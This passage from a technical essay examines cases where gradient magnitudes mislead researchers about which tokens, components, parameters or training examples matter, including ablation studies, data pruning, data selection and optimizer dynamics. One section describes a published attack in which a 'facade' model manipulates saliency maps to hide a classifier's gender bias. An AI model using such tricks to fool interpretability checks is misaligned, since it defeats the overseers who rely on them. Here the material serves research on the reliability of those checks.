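A good control mask removes tokens that are as common and as surprising as the chosen ones. To build one, we can sort all training tokens into narrow bins by their loss before training and the frequency of their type. If the chosen mask removes 300 tokens from a bin, the control removes 300 at random from the same bin. The two masks then match in count, frequency and surprisal, and nearly match in loss mass (the total loss removed). The gradient-freezing experiment on Rock Tokens used random control stretches that matched in length and frequency, but not in loss.

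Matching sets of tokens only on total loss isn't enough, because their total gradient norms can still differ. Ten tokens with a loss of 5 each have the same total loss as 100 tokens with a loss of 0.5 each. The gradient norm at the logits is roughly 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the target token, so it is about 0.99 for each of the ten tokens and 0.39 for each of the hundred. The hundred tokens therefore have about four times as much total gradient norm.

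Matching the control on loss works best for small masks. If the chosen mask removes 90% of the tokens in a high-loss bin, the control must also remove 90%, and about 90% of the tokens it removes from that bin will also be in the chosen mask. A mask as large as TAME's would overlap too much with its control for the comparison to be very useful. Masking 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens would be more informative. If TAME's scores are right, masking the top-scoring 5% should reduce misalignment much more than masking the same number of tokens with similar loss.

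Each condition needs several training seeds, with a new random control mask for each seed. It would also help to compare models that have learned the task equally well. We could stop the normally trained model when its loss on held-out, unmasked tokens matches the masked model's, then measure misalignment in both. If the normal model is no more misaligned than the masked one at that point, the mask probably only slowed training.

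Tokens need testing together as well as separately. If two sentences state the same fact, masking the answer in either one may change nothing, while masking both keeps the model from learning the fact. Adding the two separate effects would then give zero. Redundant components inside a model cause the same problem. It helps to mask each group of tokens alone, all the groups together, and all but one group, to see whether the unmasked group is enough by itself.

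## Where else have gradient statistics misled researchers?

Researchers also use gradient size to decide which parts of a network to remove, which examples to train on, whether a training run is going well, and which input words explain an answer. Each of these uses has at least one known case where gradient size was misleading.

### Components that cover for one another

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of 3 to 7 numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Each model had 20 components: 16 attention heads, which move information between positions, and four MLP layers.

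Ye measured the gradient norm of each component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. To measure each component's importance, Ye replaced its output with its average value and recorded the drop in accuracy. On reversal, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.72, so gradient size was a good guide to importance. On sorting, the correlation averaged only 0.27 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 over ten training runs. Replacing outputs with zeros gave similar results.

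Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. Among the attention heads in the sorting models, most Bloats were in the second layer and most Heroes were in the fourth. The average gradient norm was 3.3 times as large in the second layer as in the fourth, so some of the mismatch between the two rankings probably reflects a head's layer rather than what the head does. Ranking heads only against others in the same layer would test this.

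Redundancy seems to explain much of the rest. Removing one Bloat lowered sorting accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. In two of the ten models, accuracy fell to zero. The Bloats seem to substitute for one another, like two training sentences that state the same fact.

In the sorting models, removing the Bloats together did at most about four times the damage that the single removals predict, which is still strong evidence of redundancy. Ye gives the figure as 14 times, but that compares removing several components with removing one. The models had at least 3.5 Bloats each on average, so adding up the effects of removing each one alone predicts a drop of at least 11 points.

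Ye also removed the two most extreme members of each group together. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task | Hidden Heroes removed (low gradient) | Gradient Bloats removed (high gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 36.4 | 10.1 |
| Sorting | 13.9 | 25.4 |

On sorting, removing the high-gradient group did more damage, as a ranking by gradient size would suggest. So whether gradient size failed on this task depends on which ablation we use as the standard. Removing components one at a time makes the Bloats look unimportant, but that test can also be misleading when components are redundant. The sorting result is uncertain too, because the damage from removing Bloats had a standard deviation of 23.2 points across runs. The reversal result is less informative than it looks, because Ye picked the Heroes partly by how much damage removing each one did.

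Noise may also have lowered the correlation on sorting. Ye reports the models' accuracies in whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test lists per model. If so, a drop of 3.1 points amounts to about three lists, and components with effects that small are ranked largely by chance.

These examples concern components, or parts of the network. A component's gradient combines the losses on all the tokens in a batch, and its norm describes how sensitive the total loss is to that component, so it can't show what any particular token taught.

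Gradient size has worked better elsewhere. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) removes the attention heads with the smallest gradients and updates the ranking as it goes. Its models kept more of their accuracy than models with randomly removed heads, even after losing over 75% of their heads. Updating the ranking may help with redundancy, because a head's gradient can change once another head that could substitute for it is removed.

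### Large gradients on tiny weights

A parameter's gradient gives the effect of changing it slightly, but removing the parameter means moving it all the way to zero. If the loss L changed in a straight line, setting a parameter θ to zero would change it by

−θ · ∂L/∂θ

Removing a parameter of 0.001 with a gradient of 5 would change the loss by only about 0.005, while removing a parameter of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 would change it by about 0.2, so ranking the two by gradient puts them in the wrong order.

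*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) ranked the parameters of three language models by the product of weight and gradient. In Llama 3.2 3B, setting about 1,500 of the parameters with extreme scores to zero, or one in two million, brought performance close to zero on most of the paper's tests. Choosing parameters by weight or gradient alone did not consistently cause such a collapse. When 8,000 parameters chosen by the product were removed from Qwen3-4B, it answered a question about a boy sharing $20 with his siblings by repeating his name, "Greg". It solved the problem when the same number were chosen by gradient or weight alone.

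Unlike the gradient alone, the product also stays the same if a weight matrix doubles and its input halves.

However, the straight-line estimate itself fails badly here, because only the size of the score was informative, not its sign. A strongly negative score predicts that removing the parameter will lower the loss, yet the models also collapsed when Datta and colleagues removed the parameters with the most negative scores.

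The parameters a model depends on may be the wrong ones to train. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, studied a few parameters whose removal made OLMo-1B's perplexity 3,663 times as high. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't identify such parameters. They then trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B, and its accuracy on science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%. Most of the 4,096 largest weights were probably not critical individually, so this is weaker evidence about the few that were.

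### Scoring pictures before any training

Paul and colleagues originally reported that gradient norms could identify the important pictures in a dataset before any training. They averaged each picture's gradient norm over several randomly initialised networks, kept the pictures with the highest averages, and reported that training on these gave much better accuracy than training on a random selection. They inferred that even an untrained network contains a surprising amount of information about the structure of the task.

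Kirsch (2023) couldn't reproduce this result in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*. On CIFAR-10, selecting pictures by their gradient norms in untrained networks was no better than selecting at random, and in one implementation it was worse.

In a linear classifier with a softmax, as in a language model's output layer, the gradient norm is the length of the logit gradient times the length of the input. Suppose the input x is a picture's pixel values. An untrained classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of roughly 0.1, so the logit gradient has a length of √(0.9² + 9 · 0.1²), or about 0.95, for every picture, even a mislabelled one. Ranking pictures by gradient norm before training therefore depends almost entirely on ‖x‖, the overall size of the pixel values. Kirsch found a strong rank correlation between ‖x‖ and the gradient norm in real networks before training.

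The original result came from a bug in Flax, a software library. When the researchers tried to load the network saved at step 0, Flax treated the zero as a missing step number and loaded the latest saved network instead. The scores for "untrained" networks therefore came from trained ones. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper and withdrawn the claim.

Their results from a few epochs into training did hold up. Kirsch reproduced the result for the prediction-error score, and the gradient norm at the same stage worked about as well. Both scores are still common baselines. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) computes the gradient norm over the early epochs, and *Distill on a Diet* (2026) uses both scores in distillation experiments.

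How useful these scores are depends on the data and on how much of it we discard. *Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026) tested the prediction-error score across the whole range, from removing nothing to removing nearly everything. Using the score to remove about 40% of the CIFAR-10 pictures caused almost no loss of accuracy, but random removal was only about two percentage points worse. Random selection did best when nearly all the pictures were removed. Paul and colleagues had also seen accuracy drop sharply at extreme levels of removal, and suggested that keeping only the hardest pictures leaves out entire kinds of pictures that appear in the test.

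When Freese and Theunissen gave many pictures wrong labels, removing the low-scoring pictures first made accuracy collapse, because the mislabelled ones had high scores and stayed in. Removing the high-scoring pictures first improved accuracy at first, and on CIFAR-10 and MNIST it worked about as well as a ranking made with knowledge of which labels were wrong. A high score was therefore a reason to keep a picture only when the data was clean.

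### Short answers with long gradients

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to choose fine-tuning data. From about 270,000 instruction-and-answer examples, it picked the 5% whose gradients best matched those of a few sample questions from a target test. It used each example's Adam update instead of its raw gradient because training used Adam.

They averaged the loss over the tokens in each answer, and found that longer answers had smaller gradients, as we'd expect if token gradients partly cancel. Ranking by dot product therefore favoured very short answers. Ranking by cosine worked better. The table shows Llama 2 7B's test scores, with the average length of the selected data in brackets:

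| Test | Random 5% | Top 5% by dot product | Top 5% by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.5 (105 tokens) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDi QA (questions in nine languages) | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Xia and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on short answers doesn't learn to write long ones. This fits the result on the reasoning test, where the model has to write out its steps, but it doesn't explain the result on MMLU, where the model answers with a single letter. For MMLU, selecting by cosine also produced very short data, yet the model scored 2.9 points higher than with the dot product, so the dot product must have selected worse examples for some other reason as well.

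Chang and colleagues' dot product had the opposite bias, towards long passages, because they added up the token gradients instead of averaging them.

Answer length affects the cosine too. Suppose each token's gradient is the sum of a part of size 0.1, shared across the whole answer, and independent noise of size 1. Averaging removes more of the noise from a longer answer, so the cosine between the average gradient and the shared part is about 0.30 for 10 tokens and 0.95 for 1,000. If only the shared part matches the target test, longer answers score higher. The noise in real text isn't independent, as Xia and colleagues note, so the effect is probably weaker than this.

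They argue that choosing individual tokens would be better, since only some tokens in an answer help, but they thought this would take too much computation at the time. Yu and colleagues have since come closer to this by scoring a document on only its ten highest-scoring tokens.

### Gradients that grow at the end of training

Engineers track the gradient norm during large training runs to spot problems. In long runs the norm often rises quickly near the end, which can look like a problem. For *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, and the norm more than doubled towards the end. He traced most of this rise to the training settings.

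The explanation applies to layers whose outputs go through normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Doubling the weights x of such a layer doesn't change what comes out of the normalisation, but it halves the gradient g. The gradient is also perpendicular to the weights, so each SGD step makes the weights slightly longer, by Pythagoras's theorem. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, works against this. With learning rate γ and decay strength λ, the new length is given by

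‖x_new‖² = (1 − λγ)² · ‖x‖² + γ² · ‖g‖²

For small λγ, growth and shrinkage balance when

‖g‖ / ‖x‖ = √(2λ/γ)

Most training runs lower the learning rate γ towards zero at the end. The growth term falls with γ², but the shrinkage term falls only with γ, so the weights shrink and their gradients grow. Lowering γ by a factor of 100 raises the balancing ratio tenfold, though by then the weights are changing too slowly for the actual ratio to reach that value.

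This calculation doesn't depend on which tokens are in the text or how well the model predicts them. A token's gradient norm could double between two checkpoints even if the model's predictions stayed the same. Comparing norms across checkpoints can therefore make tokens seen late in training look more important than those seen early.

Defazio tested the explanation by lowering weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the balancing ratio constant. This removed most of the rise, and the model also reached a lower loss. The theory fits language models only approximately, because they use Adam-type optimizers and their layers don't always feed directly into normalisation. In an image classifier, the fix eliminated the sudden rise at the end of training but left a slower upward drift that the theory doesn't explain. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a later work on optimizers,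 adopts both the explanation and the fix.

### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

A saliency map highlights the input words with the largest gradients, and people often read it as showing which words a model relied on. It uses gradients with respect to the words' input vectors in a trained model. These measure how sensitive one prediction is to each word in its context, not what the model learned from those words in training.

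In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed that someone can change a saliency map almost at will. They trained a small "facade" model to give nearly the same score to every possible answer but to have very large gradients at words they chose. They then added its outputs to those of a normal text classifier based on BERT. On a sentiment task, the merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time, but the share of sentences in which the first word had the highest saliency rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. When the facade targeted common words such as "the", the share in which one of those words had the highest saliency rose from 13.9% to 97.2%.

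This is possible because a function can have a steep slope even when its value hardly changes. For example, 0.001 · sin(10,000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. Adding it to a model's output would barely affect the predictions, but it could dominate the gradients.

The merger affected a method called integrated gradients much less. This method adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, so slopes in opposite directions mostly cancel. It ranked the first word highest in 2.2% of sentences before the merger and 2.8% after it. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure rose to 47.8%.

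They also used a facade to hide gender bias in a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians. Gender pronouns had 15% more saliency than the average word in the original model and 56% less in the merged model, though the two models were almost equally accurate.

This was a deliberate attack, so it shows that saliency can be badly wrong but doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary models. Researchers still use related scores, including the one in *TokenSeek*.

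### The failures by cause

Most of these failures, and the others involving tokens and training examples, have one or more of seven causes:

| Cause | Why gradient size misleads | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Unlikely targets have large gradients, whether or not they are useful | Low-probability tokens in reinforcement learning; wrong labels in Freese and Theunissen's data |
| Frequency | A common token type collects gradients from many occurrences | Output-layer gradients of common tokens |
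| Length | Sums favour long texts and averages favour short ones | Long passages in fact tracing; short answers in Xia and colleagues' selection |
| Layer or scale | The gradient depends on the layer, the size of the weights and inputs, and how far a slope extends | Ye's early layers; Datta and colleagues' parameters; Kirsch's untrained networks; Defazio's late rise; Wang and colleagues' facades |
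| Timing | The gradient shrinks once the model has learned to predict the token | Low-loss bias in data attribution |
| Redundancy | Several components or examples can do the same job, so none is essential alone | Ye's sorting models |
| Missing direction | Gradients can cancel, or have no effect on the behaviour in question | Fair coin flips; outliers in influence rankings |
| No failure | Gradient size tracked importance | Ye's reversal models; head removal in *Greedy-Gnorm*; Paul and colleagues' early scores on clean pictures |
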